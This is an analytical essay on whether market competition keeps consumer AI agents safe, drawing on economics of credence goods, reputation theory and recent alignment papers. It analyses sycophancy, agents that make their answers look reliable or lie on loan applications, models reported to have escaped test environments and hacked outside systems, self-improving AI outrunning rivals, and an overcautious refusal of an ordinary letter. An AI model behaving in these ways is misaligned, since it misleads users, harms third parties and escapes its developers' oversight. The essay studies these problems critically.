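# Market competition as the assumed force keeping commercial AI friendly

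## What the market argument says and what it needs to be true

The market argument is the claim that customers reward helpful, safe AI, so competing companies will supply it. People stop buying from a baker whose bread makes them ill, and bakers know this, so they are careful about their flour. By the same reasoning, a company whose AI systems deceive, disobey or injure its customers will lose them to a rival. If that is right, ordinary business will produce a good deal of AI safety without anybody having to plan for it.

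In a hypothetical example, a couple wants an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, to manage their savings and bills. One agent is free and another costs $20 a month, so they try the free one. The free agent moves $10,000 from an account paying 1% interest to one paying 4%, which earns them an extra $300 a year, but then fails to pay the electricity bill two months in a row. They cancel, sign up for the paid agent and tell their friends why. The company behind the free agent sees customers leaving, then finds and fixes the fault without a regulator ordering it to.

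Products close to these two agents reached the public in 2026. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a service that reads a subscriber's balances, transactions, investments and debts and answers questions about them, but cannot make changes to the accounts. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents Muse as an agent that does the work itself, across the apps a person uses and with as much access as that person grants. Muse is free for most users, with paid plans at $20 and $100 a month, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. It is unsettled how much access such agents will have to bank accounts. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* that major US banks were restricting their access over security concerns. Savers do have something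 to gain, since an estimate cited by The Investor (2026) in *Will AI agents like Muse mean the end of personal finance?*, a post on the British money blog Monevator, puts £327 billion in accounts paying less than 1.5%.

### The six steps

The couple's story ends well because six things are true in it. The full market argument needs all six to be true of AI in general.

1. Customers want safe and helpful AI. The couple want their bills paid and their savings in a decent account, and they would not knowingly choose an agent that misleads them.
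2. Customers can tell which product is safe and helpful. The missed electricity payments produced a reminder from the supplier. Had the fault left no trace, the couple would have stayed where they were.
3. Customers can switch. A second agent existed, and moving to it took an evening. After three years it might have taken longer, because the old agent would know the household's habits and the new one would have to learn them from nothing.
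4. Companies earn enough from loyal customers to care. A household that pays $20 a month for five years brings in $1,200, and a company that stands to lose this has a reason to spend money on quality (economists put the trade-off between that future income and the savings from skimping today into a formula, the reputation condition). On a free plan the income has to come from somewhere else, such as upgrades or advertising, and the incentive depends on where.
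5. What is good for customers is good for everyone else. The couple rewarded an agent for serving the couple. Their neighbors, their bank and other borrowers had no say in the matter.
6. All this still holds as AI becomes far more capable. The couple can follow what a bill-paying agent does. They could not follow an agent that outclassed every human adviser, and perhaps the company's own engineers could not either.

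The claims about wants, judgment, switching and profit explain why a company would serve its customers. The other two extend that conclusion to people who are not customers and to a future that may look very different. Someone can consistently accept the explanation and reject both extensions, and much of the disagreement about the market argument takes this form.

### What a buyer can judge

Whether customers can tell a good agent from a bad one depends on the feature they are judging. Economists classify product features by when, if ever, buyers find out about them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which buyers can determine by inspecting a product before purchase, from experience qualities, which they discover only afterwards. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives clothes as a typical example of the first and wine as an example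 of the second. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which buyers cannot judge even after using the product.

Car repair is the standard illustration of a credence quality. Suppose a car breaks down and needs only an adjustment to the motor, but the mechanic replaces the entire engine and the car runs again. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) explain in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that the owner can see whether the problem is gone, but not whether a cheaper repair would have fixed it, because the owner lacks the mechanic's knowledge of what the car needed. Many patients are in a similar position, as is a taxi passenger who doesn't know the city and can't tell whether the driver took the shortest route.

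A single AI agent has all three kinds of quality. Before signing up, the couple can check the monthly price and whether the agent can move money or only look at it. Within a few months they learn whether it pays bills on time and explains itself clearly. But suppose it recommends a new mortgage that cuts their payment by $90 a month, when another lender would have cut it by $160. They are pleased, and they cannot tell from their bank statements that they could have saved another $70 a month. They also cannot tell whether the agent favors lenders that pay its maker, or how it would behave in a kind of financial emergency that has not happened yet. That last uncertainty matters a great deal for AI safety, because years of good service are weak evidence of how an agent would behave in situations that did not arise during those years.

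So the step about judgment is several claims, one for each feature, and some can be true while others are false. What buyers can judge can also change, because an expert can test the product and publish results that buyers could never have worked out themselves. OpenAI worked with more than 50 finance professionals to grade ChatGPT on difficult money questions, and reported a score of 79 out of 100 for the service's default model. The couple can read that score before they subscribe, but whether it helps them depends on how far they trust a company's test of its own product.

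### Whose wishes the AI serves

The phrase "safe and helpful" doesn't specify for whom. The market is supposed to deliver what is technically called alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what it is meant to pursue. This definition doesn't specify whose intentions count either, and different people may intend the system to pursue different things. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that the useful question is whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost".

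In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two kinds of AI alignment. A system has direct alignment when its goals are consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. The operator is whoever creates, runs and controls the system. Korinek and Balwit treat the operator as a single party for simplicity, but note that it could be several.

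With a consumer AI agent, a company trains the agent and keeps it running, and the user gives it instructions. This leaves three sets of wishes to distinguish: the user's, the company's and society's. For such a product, direct alignment is best understood as serving the user's wishes. The market argument is a theory of why a company that could build an agent to serve its own wishes would find it more profitable to build one that serves the user's.

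Direct alignment can fail without any bad intent. Korinek and Balwit divide the task into working out what one wants, conveying it to the system, and having the system turn it into the right actions. The couple might ask for the best interest rate and forget to mention that they will soon need cash for a new boiler, so the agent locks their savings away for a year. The market argument is promising for faults like this, because the couple will notice, and a rival company could attract customers with an agent that asks about upcoming expenses.

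Two of Korinek and Balwit's examples show the difference between direct and social alignment. Ted builds a program to screen résumés and leaves race out of the training data to avoid racial bias. The program infers race anyway from names, addresses and schools, and its decisions are biased. Ted did not get what he wanted, so this is a failure of direct alignment. Mark builds a recommendation system to maximize the time and attention users give to a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarization, and changes nothing. His system did exactly what he asked, so the failure is one of social alignment. If Mark is instead dismayed by the polarization, Korinek and Balwit count the same system, with the same effects, as a failure of direct alignment, because he gave it too narrow a goal.

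The two kinds of alignment differ because of externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on someone who is neither the agent's buyer nor its seller. If the couple's agent overstates their income on a loan application, they get a cheaper loan and the agent's maker keeps a happy customer, but the lender carries a risk it did not agree to. Externalities can also be good. An agent that reports a fraudulent website protects people who have never heard of the agent.

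Some externalities are not a concern, which complicates the step from customers to everyone else. When agents move savings to better accounts, the old banks lose cheap deposits. The Investor relays a *Financial Times* calculation that US bank valuations could fall by $500 billion if deposits always went where they earned most, and considers the figure probably too high. Bank shareholders would bear that loss, but competition normally works by drawing customers to better offers, and Korinek and Balwit point out that society's norms permit this. A bank run would be more worrying, because if many agents pulled deposits from one bank on the same afternoon, the bank could fail and harm people who had made no decision. Experts consider such runs possible but unlikely, partly because most depositors rarely move their money (Crosman, 2026, *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*).

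Korinek and Balwit base their definition of social alignment on what people broadly agree on. Society ranks some outcomes but not all of them. Nearly everyone, for example, prefers saving lives to not saving them. A system is socially aligned if its choices never contradict that partial ranking. For the market argument to hold by this standard, pleasing customers must not lead AI systems to do things that society generally agrees they should not do, though not every purchase has to benefit every bystander. Customers with a conscience could help by refusing to buy from companies that harm others. Korinek and Balwit count such pressure among the informal norms that keep companies in check, but they think laws are indispensable too.

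### Where the steps could fail

Each of the main difficulties for the market argument bears on a particular step.

- Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, puts in doubt that customers want safe and helpful AI, since they may like the flattery better.
- Engagement optimization, which is designing or training a product to increase how often or how long people use it, undermines the step about loyal customers, because a company can profit from people who keep coming back to something that does them little good.
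- Faults in credence qualities undermine the claim that customers can tell which product is safe.
- A race, meaning competition in which arriving first brings a large reward, so that delay is costly, also affects the step about loyal customers, whose future business may be worth less to a company than getting there first.
- Harm to people who are not customers breaks the link between what is good for customers and what is good for everyone else.
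- A future in which people are no longer the main buyers threatens the claim that the whole arrangement survives as AI becomes far more capable.

Switching matters to every difficulty on this list, although it is not listed separately. A customer who notices a fault and stays anyway puts little pressure on the company.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who appeal to competition can be making claims of very different strength. The weakest is that AI products turn out safer or more useful with several sellers than with one. The claim can hold for bill payments but not for mortgage advice. For at least some features, some of the time, customers must care about the feature, notice how good it is, switch sellers over it, and matter to the company's profits. The claim is true even if the improvement is small.

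A bolder claim is that competition for customers, backed only by ordinary contract and fraud law, is enough to make AI as safe as society needs. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg comes close to this claim when he writes that alignment to individuals' interests "should be sufficient" for the balance of power he thinks a safe future depends on. For the claim to be true, all six steps must hold for every fault that could do grave damage. A single catastrophic fault that the market failed to catch would refute it, even if the market dealt well with minor faults such as late electricity bills.

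The third claim is that competition makes coordination or regulation unnecessary, so companies need not agree to slow down and legislatures need not pass new laws. *Mark Zuckerberg says market forces can keep AI safe* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued for this in September 2026. Anyone who thinks competition is enough has a reason to accept the claim. But someone could also accept it while granting that competition leaves real dangers in place, because they think regulators would be slow or clumsy and would make matters worse. That argument depends on a comparison between markets and governments, which none of the six steps provides. Likewise, a critic who proves that competition is not enough still has to show that some particular law or agreement would do better.

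## Where industry visions and scenarios rely on the market argument

Mark Zuckerberg has made the fullest public case for the market argument, in an essay that Meta published on August 10, 2026, and again in a short post on X on September 15. The essay opens with what people might do with superintelligence, meaning AI that goes beyond human ability, but most of it is about risks and policy, from jobs to national security. The market argument appears late, in the part about how humanity keeps control of AI. It takes up only a few paragraphs but matters more to that part than its length suggests.

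### From trust to a balance of power

Zuckerberg denies that a single superintelligence could be good for everyone, because people disagree about values and a system that served some of them would have to work against others. He wants billions of agents, each serving one person. By alignment he means that an agent shares its user's goals and values, within legal and safety limits, and he complains that most labs use the word for enforcing a central set of values. His example is a leading model that refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the ground that standardized testing is unethical. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, he promises direct alignment with the user.

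Zuckerberg argues that people will not hand sensitive details and tasks to an agent they distrust, and that they will distrust an agent that acts against them because it follows its maker's values instead of theirs. In his view, no company can therefore get billions of people to adopt its agents without solving alignment first. He concludes that if billions of people come to use and scrutinize personal agents, companies must have solved alignment to individuals' interests.

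If mass adoption requires alignment, then mass adoption proves alignment, but the requirement holds only for faults that users can detect. Zuckerberg mentions scrutiny without explaining how a user would scrutinize, for instance, an agent's choice of mortgage lender. He also promises a private mode in which not even Meta can see a user's information. That is a good reason to trust an agent with one's bank statements, but it also means that the user may be the only person able to notice when something has gone wrong in that mode.

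Zuckerberg accepts that serving each user well is different from serving everyone, and he relies on what he calls a balance of power to connect the two. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, he expects that justice would be fairer than it is today. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity, where a single superintelligent attacker could break into almost anything, while widely available AI would help everyone repair their systems. Agents with different users would compete with and check one another, as people and companies do in an economy, and several labs whose models have different values would add a further check.

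The idea is that when the couple's agent overstates their income on a loan application, the lender's own agent catches the lie. This mechanism differs from customer choice, which wouldn't protect the lender because the couple are happy with their agent and have no reason to cancel. It works only if the agents on both sides are roughly equal in ability, which Zuckerberg hopes to secure by distributing AI widely. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and sell extra computing power through an auction, but a bank can usually outbid a household.

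Some harms have no opposing party, because each user gets what they asked for and nobody's agent has a reason to object. Tech Policy Press' *No, Zuckerberg, the future is not just for individuals* grants that an agent that is always available can be a lifeline for isolated people, but argues that a population supported by private agents may gradually stop building the ties that hold a society together.

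The essay also says little about where the money comes from, as PPC Land notes in *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*. Meta has long earned nearly all of its revenue from advertising, so the omission is odd in an argument about why companies will serve their users.

### Liability and the delay to Muse

In the September post, Zuckerberg (2026) applied this reasoning to policy. Leaders of other AI companies were calling for the industry to slow down, and he replied that each lab already has the incentive and the ability to train its models safely at its own pace. He argued that labs have a "strong natural incentive" to improve alignment because people won't want agents that fail to do what they ask. He also predicted that trust and alignment would become the capabilities that set agents apart, and that a lab that neglected alignment would fall behind.

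Zuckerberg added a second incentive, liability, which is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026) summarizes his position as the view that competition and liability together give companies enough reason to act individually. Liability may protect people who aren't customers. For example, a lender that loses money on a false application has no subscription to cancel, but it may be able to sue. Legislatures and courts make liability law, so Zuckerberg is relying on more than the market here. It is hard to tell how much he relies on liability, since he gives it one sentence.

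His evidence is Muse, an agent that Meta delayed by several months to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to wait as well. This supports his argument, because a common worry about competition is that no company will accept a delay on its own. But he doesn't describe what Meta found or fixed during those months, and the example is hard to reconcile with his essay's claims that AI is probably the most competitive industry in history and that even a two-month lead is incredibly valuable. Either Meta gave up a great deal for safety, or a lead in consumer agents is worth less than he thinks, or Meta had no lead to lose.

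The rest of the post lists things Meta does that other labs could copy, such as hiring independent evaluators. In the essay, Zuckerberg also gives governments a large role. Labs would share unfinished versions of their models with the government so that it could repair critical systems early, and the government would control the physical production of dangerous biological and chemical materials. Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for each release. For misuse by criminals or terrorists, he relies mainly on well-equipped defenders and the state. He uses the market argument only for the danger that AI itself stops serving people, which many researchers consider the hardest problem.

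### The lab that holds back

Zuckerberg weakens his own case with one concession about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Once that becomes possible, he writes, any lab that doesn't let its AI direct substantial computing power toward improving itself will "inherently fall behind".

Zuckerberg says a self-improving system that worked on its own efficiency might get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, from each gigawatt of electricity. At 100 times, a system running on 1% of the world's computing power would slightly outweigh all the rest, since 1 × 100 is more than 99. In general terms, Zuckerberg too concludes that such a system could become the single dominant superintelligence that his balance of power is meant to prevent.

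His remedy is for Meta, other labs and cloud companies to build so much computing capacity that they can keep up in self-improvement while still committing the "significant majority" of it to people's own goals. In September he said Meta had made this commitment. But as his own example shows, most of the chips may not provide most of the intelligence. The remedy works only if the labs pass efficiency gains on to the agents that serve people, or if several labs reach self-improvement at about the same time and none gets far ahead. He discusses the second possibility and admits there may be no way to count on such systems being benevolent.

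The market argument does not cover AI engaged in recursive self-improvement, which Zuckerberg writes is by definition advancing its own goals. A lab would run such a system internally, for the lab's own advantage, and never sell it, so the couple could not refuse it as they can refuse an agent they distrust. For this case he proposes that labs watch the system's objectives and, if they see signs of harmful behavior, "coordinate and adjust appropriately". Companies would therefore act together only after something had started to go wrong.

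He has now predicted that labs neglecting alignment will lose customers and that labs holding back from self-improvement will lose their technical lead. Both could be true, but they create opposite incentives whenever a lab isn't yet sure that its self-improving system is safe. Neither the essay nor the post gives a reason to expect that the pressure from customers would be stronger.

### Huang's false choice

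Jensen Huang reached a similar position on the same day with a shorter argument. He was speaking at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's annual conference, where Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic had just repeated his call for the industry to slow down. Huang said that AI needed no new laws or regulations, as Stanciuc reports in *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (2026). He said a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, and otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him calling the supposed conflict between innovation, speed and safe products "a false choice", because a company can have all three.

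Taken literally, Huang's phrase means only that a well-run company can be both quick and careful, which few people would deny. The market argument depends on the stronger claim that competition will make companies careful even when care slows them down. The phrase doesn't include that claim, but Huxiu's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026), a Chinese report on the event, supplies the missing step by reporting that Huang thinks market mechanisms and existing product liability law are enough to punish defective products. These are the same two incentives Zuckerberg named, and Huang uses them to argue that regulation is unnecessary.

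Huang also called safety "an engineering problem", according to Newtalk's *AI發展太快？* (2026). Ordinary engineering is a good comparison for the bill-paying agent, which its maker can test and hold back until it works, but a weaker one for some recent accidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped the environments where the company was training and testing them and broke into outside computer systems. This happened before any customer had bought anything, so postponing the release would not have prevented it. Huang's advice covers this case, since he said companies must build their test environments safely. But the market incentive to follow that advice is weaker, because customers can't see a company's test environment and seldom choose a product because of it.

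Huang's tone has varied. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, reports that in August he said labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. By September 18 he was telling an interviewer that companies should develop AI "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*, 2026), and he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. The two positions are compatible if Huang believes that no lab is out of control. He also has a commercial interest in fast development, since AI companies would buy fewer Nvidia chips if they slowed down. That doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to examine his argument, and the part about customers is short.

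### Faith in markets without the argument

Other well-known optimists believe in markets at least as strongly, but they do not necessarily hold the market argument. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Marc Andreessen (2023), co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, praises market discipline, by which he means that sellers who fail to attract buyers must either learn and change or leave the market. He also quotes Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker. These claims would become the market argument if combined with the premise that buyers want safe AI and can recognize it.

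Andreessen at most implies the market argument. He doesn't make it in his passage on AI, where he writes that AI can save lives and that any slowdown will lead to deaths. Elsewhere in the manifesto he declares that "all the machines work for us". He takes for granted that an AI agent works for its user, which the market argument is supposed to establish.

*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), an earlier essay on the website of his firm, a16z, gives a different explanation for why AI will be safe. It describes AI as "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". Andreessen wants big AI companies to build as fast and aggressively as they can, without government protection from competitors. His stated reason is that this gives society the largest benefit from the technology. He wants governments and companies to work together on defenses against people who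 would use AI to do harm. In his account, competition makes AI useful and abundant, while human control and active defense keep it safe. He doesn't use the market argument, even though he ends up close to Huang on policy. Showing that customers can't judge AI safety therefore wouldn't refute his case. A critic would have to challenge his assumption that people will remain in control.

In *Superagency*, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and journalist Greg Beato come closer to the market argument (Hoffman and Beato, 2025). They treat innovation and safety as reinforcing each other, and they favor what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, releasing systems gradually and correcting them based on experience. In a review, the information architect Jorge Arango quotes a view Hoffman sympathizes with, that the fastest way to make AI safer and more useful is to give access to many users with different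 values and intentions.

That is partly a claim about information. People use a product in ways its makers never thought of, and so they find faults that no laboratory test would have turned up. Early versions of ChatGPT made up facts, for example, and wide use showed how often. But a company that knows about a fault still needs a reason to fix it, and the market argument is about that reason. According to Shortform's *1-Page PDF Summary of Superagency*, Hoffman and Beato also argue that competition encourages responsible development because companies with poor safety records lose credibility and market share. If the paraphrase is fair, they make the market argument, though as one support among several. They also want specialized oversight bodies and rules that adapt as evidence arrives, so they can't think competition is enough by itself.

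Hoffman and Beato encourage people to reward responsible companies with their business, but Shortform objects that this assumes people can switch. In 2019 the journalist Kashmir Hill tried to live without Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft and found it nearly impossible, partly because so many other websites ran on their services. AI agents may turn out to be easier to leave. But if customers can't avoid any of the competing companies, a company's reputation for safety puts little pressure on it.

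In *What Could Possibly Go Right?*, an excerpt from the book's introduction, Hoffman and Beato also argue that attempts to ban or contain a technology tend to fail because groups, companies and countries compete, and that coordination gets harder as the technology gets more powerful. They conclude that people do more to prevent a bad future by building a good one than by prohibiting things. This argument does not depend on customers being good judges of AI safety. Hoffman, an early funder of OpenAI who sits on Microsoft's board, discloses these interests and says they make him more attentive to the dangers.

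Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, contains a more unusual variant of the market argument. Drexler expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, each built for a bounded task, and he argues that a general agent pursuing its own goals would offer little that these services couldn't. If he is right, the most dangerous product would have few buyers because a safer one already does the job. Customers wouldn't need to recognize the danger, which is the hardest step in Zuckerberg's version. However, Drexler only implies this argument, and it concerns what people would have reason to build and use. A lab that wanted a self-improving system to get ahead of its rivals would have a reason to build one regardless of customer demand.

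### Safety as a selling point in fiction

In the stories collected in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), safety is part of what the manufacturer U.S. Robots sells. The company builds three laws into its robots and reassures a frightened public by pointing to the first, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow a human being to come to harm. In "Little Lost Robot", though, it supplies a government research project with a few robots that lack the clause about inaction, and keeps the change secret. The project has good reason to ask for them, because ordinary robots keep rushing in to rescue staff from radiation that is harmless in small doses. Everyone else goes on trusting a guarantee that no longer holds for every robot. The market argument assumes that what buyers want also keeps the public safe, but in this story the customer wants a less safe robot and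 the company supplies it.

Some recent scenarios openly reject the argument. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, governments slow the development of AI, so its pace no longer depends on what companies can sell. In scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, market incentives do influence companies but encourage superficial fixes. The couple's agent shows how that could happen. After complaints about missed electricity payments, its maker could fix whatever makes the agent lose track of bills, or it could add a reminder for electricity bills alone. Both would stop the complaints, and the reminder is cheaper. Customers who judge the agent by their electricity bills would reward both repairs equally until it missed a different payment, such as the house insurance.

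## How competition can improve AI products when buyers notice faults

A company that chooses the cheap reminder over the full repair saves money this year, but it may lose the couple and everyone they talk to when the agent misses a different payment. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when such a loss is large enough to keep a company honest. They assumed that no court enforces promises about quality, and that managers care about money and place no value on honesty for its own sake. If customers can discipline such companies, the market argument does not depend on anyone's good intentions.

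### When honesty pays

Klein and Leffler consider a product whose quality buyers discover only by using it. A company can promise high quality, charge for it and deliver something cheaper. Buyers talk to one another, so by the next period they all know about the deception and never trust the company again. The company has to weigh one period of extra profit against all the profit it would lose afterwards.

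The reputation condition extends this idea to customers who may fail to notice. Let π be the company's profit per period while its customers stay, s the extra it gains in a period by cutting quality, and q the chance that customers notice and leave for good. The weight δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the company values a dollar of next period's profit compared with a dollar now. If the company keeps quality up forever, its profits are worth

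π + δπ + δ²π + … = π/(1 − δ).

The company collects the π at the start of this sum whatever it does, so it can lose only the rest, which comes to δπ/(1 − δ). Cutting quality for one period brings in s and loses that future with probability q. The company therefore keeps quality up if

s ≤ qδπ/(1 − δ).

In Klein and Leffler's version, every buyer finds out, so q is 1. The condition is then that the gain from cheating must not exceed one period's profit divided by the interest rate.

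Suppose a company earns $10 million a year from its agent (π = 10), could save $20 million by skimping on testing for a year (s = 20), and counts next year's profit at 90% of this year's (δ = 0.9). Its future profits are worth 0.9 × 10/0.1 = $90 million today. If customers notice the skimping with probability q, it costs the company more than it saves, on average, when 90q exceeds 20, or when q is above about 0.22. With an even chance of being noticed, the company risks an expected $45 million to save $20 million. With a one in ten chance, it risks $9 million and will skimp. The threshold is the same for a company that plans to skimp every year until its customers leave.

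This is encouraging for the market argument, because customers need to catch the company less than a quarter of the time even though the saving equals two years of profit. The calculation is the same whether the company faces a 22% chance of losing all its customers or is certain to lose 22% of them, so a fairly small group of attentive customers can protect the rest. But q requires customers to leave as well as notice the fault. If half of those who notice stay anyway, because the agent has learned their habits, the chance of noticing has to be about 0.44. For faults that customers can hardly ever detect, q is close to zero, so the company has almost no incentive to avoid them.

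Customers sometimes notice subtler faults than an unpaid bill. In an experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people who got advice from a deliberately more sycophantic version of a model found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version. They were also less keen to use it again. That result matters most for a company's profits, but the evidence for it was weaker (p < 0.10). The altered model was much more sycophantic than products on the market, so the experiment doesn't settle whether people would notice milder sycophancy.

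### Why too much competition can hurt

Profit, π, is on the right-hand side of the reputation condition, so more competition is not always better. If rivals push the price down until it just covers the cost of a good product, π is zero and the company has no profit to lose. Klein and Leffler conclude that at this price companies always cheat, even when every buyer would hear about it. Buyers who understand this won't pay extra for promised quality, and the better product disappears from the market.

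The remedy is a price above cost, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money" that customers pay to keep a company honest. A high price attracts new companies, and their competition would normally lower it. In Klein and Leffler's account, companies compete instead by spending on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a celebrity endorsement. Over the long run they earn only an ordinary return, but this spending acts like a deposit. By this logic, an AI company's famous name is a better guarantee than its data centers, because the company could still rent out the data centers if its customers left.

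Klein and Leffler cite as evidence that unbranded aspirin had 7% of the ordinary aspirin market but only 1% of the children's aspirin market. Parents apparently paid more for a brand when a bad product would do more harm. The comparison is consistent with the theory but is a weak test of it.

*Safety vs. Performance* (2024) models an AI market in which an established company risks serious damage to its reputation if its system behaves unsafely, while a new company with few users attracts less scrutiny. The new company can enter the market more easily because it can get away with a lower standard of safety. The pressure of reputation on a leading company can therefore help a less careful rival catch up, at least until the rival is large enough to attract close scrutiny.

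Klein and Leffler also point out that reputation fails if everyone knows when a company will make its last sale. The company would cheat in the final period, so customers would buy only the basic product then. With no sales of the better product left to lose, the company would also cheat in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. An uncertain end date avoids the problem. They also suggest that government quality standards may cost less than relying on reputation where cheating is very profitable and contracts are hard to write. Their theory therefore supports the claim that competition improves products without showing that it makes regulation unnecessary.

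### Looking reliable

In the reputation condition, a company chooses how good its product is. Sometimes the company can't make the product any better and can only choose how to present its answers. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, study a company that advertises a very accurate model. The model may be less accurate on users' own questions, but the company wants users to think it is equally accurate there. Cheng and Reshidi prove that fully truthful answers are never the company's best policy, however users check them.

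Suppose the couple think a house is worth $300,000, and the agent finds evidence pointing to $400,000. A highly accurate agent would give that evidence a lot of weight and answer, say, $380,000, while a less accurate one should give it less weight and answer $340,000. Because answers far from the couple's own estimate suggest accuracy, the maker of the weaker agent gains by having it exaggerate. With these figures and no checking, the best answer for that maker in Cheng and Reshidi's model is about $357,000. If the couple check every answer equally often, the exaggeration shrinks but never disappears. If they check surprising answers much more often than expected ones, some answers shift toward what the couple already believed, because those answers are checked less.

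So q can differ from one answer to the next, and a company can steer its product toward answers with a low q. The result is theoretical, and Cheng and Reshidi take users' checking habits as given. But it reveals a gap in the reputation argument that more vigilant customers would not necessarily close. The couple would do better to check some of the answers they agree with.

### Rivals that want different things

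Reputation gives each company a reason to serve its customers well. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study a different mechanism, which could help users even if every company's AI were misaligned. They assume that each company cares about what the user ends up doing, whether or not the user consulted its AI, and designs its AI to influence that decision. The companies don't compete for subscription fees.

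Their main example is a doctor who gets advice from several medical AI models, each made or sponsored by a drug company. Each company wants patients to get better but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. The following made-up scores, out of 100, show how these biases can cancel out.

| | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the patient | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Value to company A | 80 | 60 | 40 |
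| Value to company B | 50 | 90 | 40 |
| Value to company C | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Average of the three companies | 60 | 70 | 50 |

Each company adds 30 points to its own drug, so each ranks its own drug first. But the average in every column is exactly 10 points above the patient's benefit, and ranking the drugs by these averages gives the same order the doctor would choose.

Collina and colleagues call the general assumption market alignment. It holds if some weighted average of the companies' goals comes close to the user's goal. In symbols, there must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to one, and a constant c such that

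|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action a and every state of the world y. Here Uᵢ is what company i gains, u is what the user gains, and ε is the largest error. In the doctor's case the weights are one third each, c is −10 and ε is zero. Nobody has to know the weights or calculate the average. It is enough that they exist.

To see why this helps the doctor, suppose the three models have left her believing that drug A is best. If she prescribed drug B instead, company B would gain 40 points and company C would gain 10. Either company could get her to switch by offering an honest model, which she would use, so the situation is unstable. In general, when ε is zero and the user does worse than she would with a perfectly aligned model, the weighted average of the companies' payoffs is also lower, so at least one company would gain by offering such a model. When ε is larger, the user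 can fall short by up to 2ε, because the average may be ε too high for one outcome and ε too low for another.

This argument is about Nash equilibria, situations where no company can gain by changing its model while the others keep theirs. Collina and colleagues prove versions of the argument for three kinds of user.

One version covers a user who consults all the models and makes the best possible use of them. It assumes that a perfectly aligned model could lead her to the best action given everything she and the models know. In every equilibrium, her payoff is then within 2ε of what she would get from that action.

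A less calculating user reports her honest beliefs at each turn of the conversation and usually picks the option that looks best. The result for her requires that her information and the models' information overlap, so that learning one makes the other less valuable. She also comes close to the ideal, but with extra losses from her imprecise choices and from imperfect communication. The guarantee is weak in practice. If there are four options, valued on a scale from 0 to 1, and she is 2.7 times as likely to choose an option that is better by 0.1, the formula guarantees a communication loss below 0.15 only after roughly 10²⁷ exchanges. That is a worst case, and ordinary conversations may need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

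The remaining version is closest to what the couple did. The user evaluates every model, picks the one that serves her best and uses only that. She gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned supplier would give her, and no assumption about information is necessary. However, the theorem assumes that she can tell which supplier serves her best, so it can't be used to defend that step in the market argument.

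AI companies with different goals have to respond to one another for the user to benefit. Collina and colleagues show why with a courtroom example. A judge knows that a defendant is guilty with probability two thirds, and scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor always wants a conviction and the defense attorney always wants an acquittal, and their goals add up exactly to the judge's. If each ignores the other, the prosecutor says nothing useful, because the judge would convict anyway. The defense attorney reports "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones, the most the judge will go along with. The judge then scores 5/3 on average instead of 2. A prosecutor who took the defense into account would gain by exposing the guilty defendants.

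### What the experiments found

Collina and colleagues ran several experiments to test whether market alignment is plausible. In one, a language model stood in for a human user. They told it to judge like an ordinary person with common sense and had it score 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. They then had another model rephrase the instruction in 100 ways, which produced 100 imperfect imitations of the same user. The best weighted combination of these imitations had a squared error about 52% lower than the best single imitation.

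They repeated the exercise with films from the MovieLens dataset, using real people's average rating as the target. The best combination cut the error by about 71% when the weights had to add up to one, and by about 75% without that restriction. A simple average did worse than the best single imitation. A user who averages the answers of several chatbots may therefore gain nothing, even when the right weights would help.

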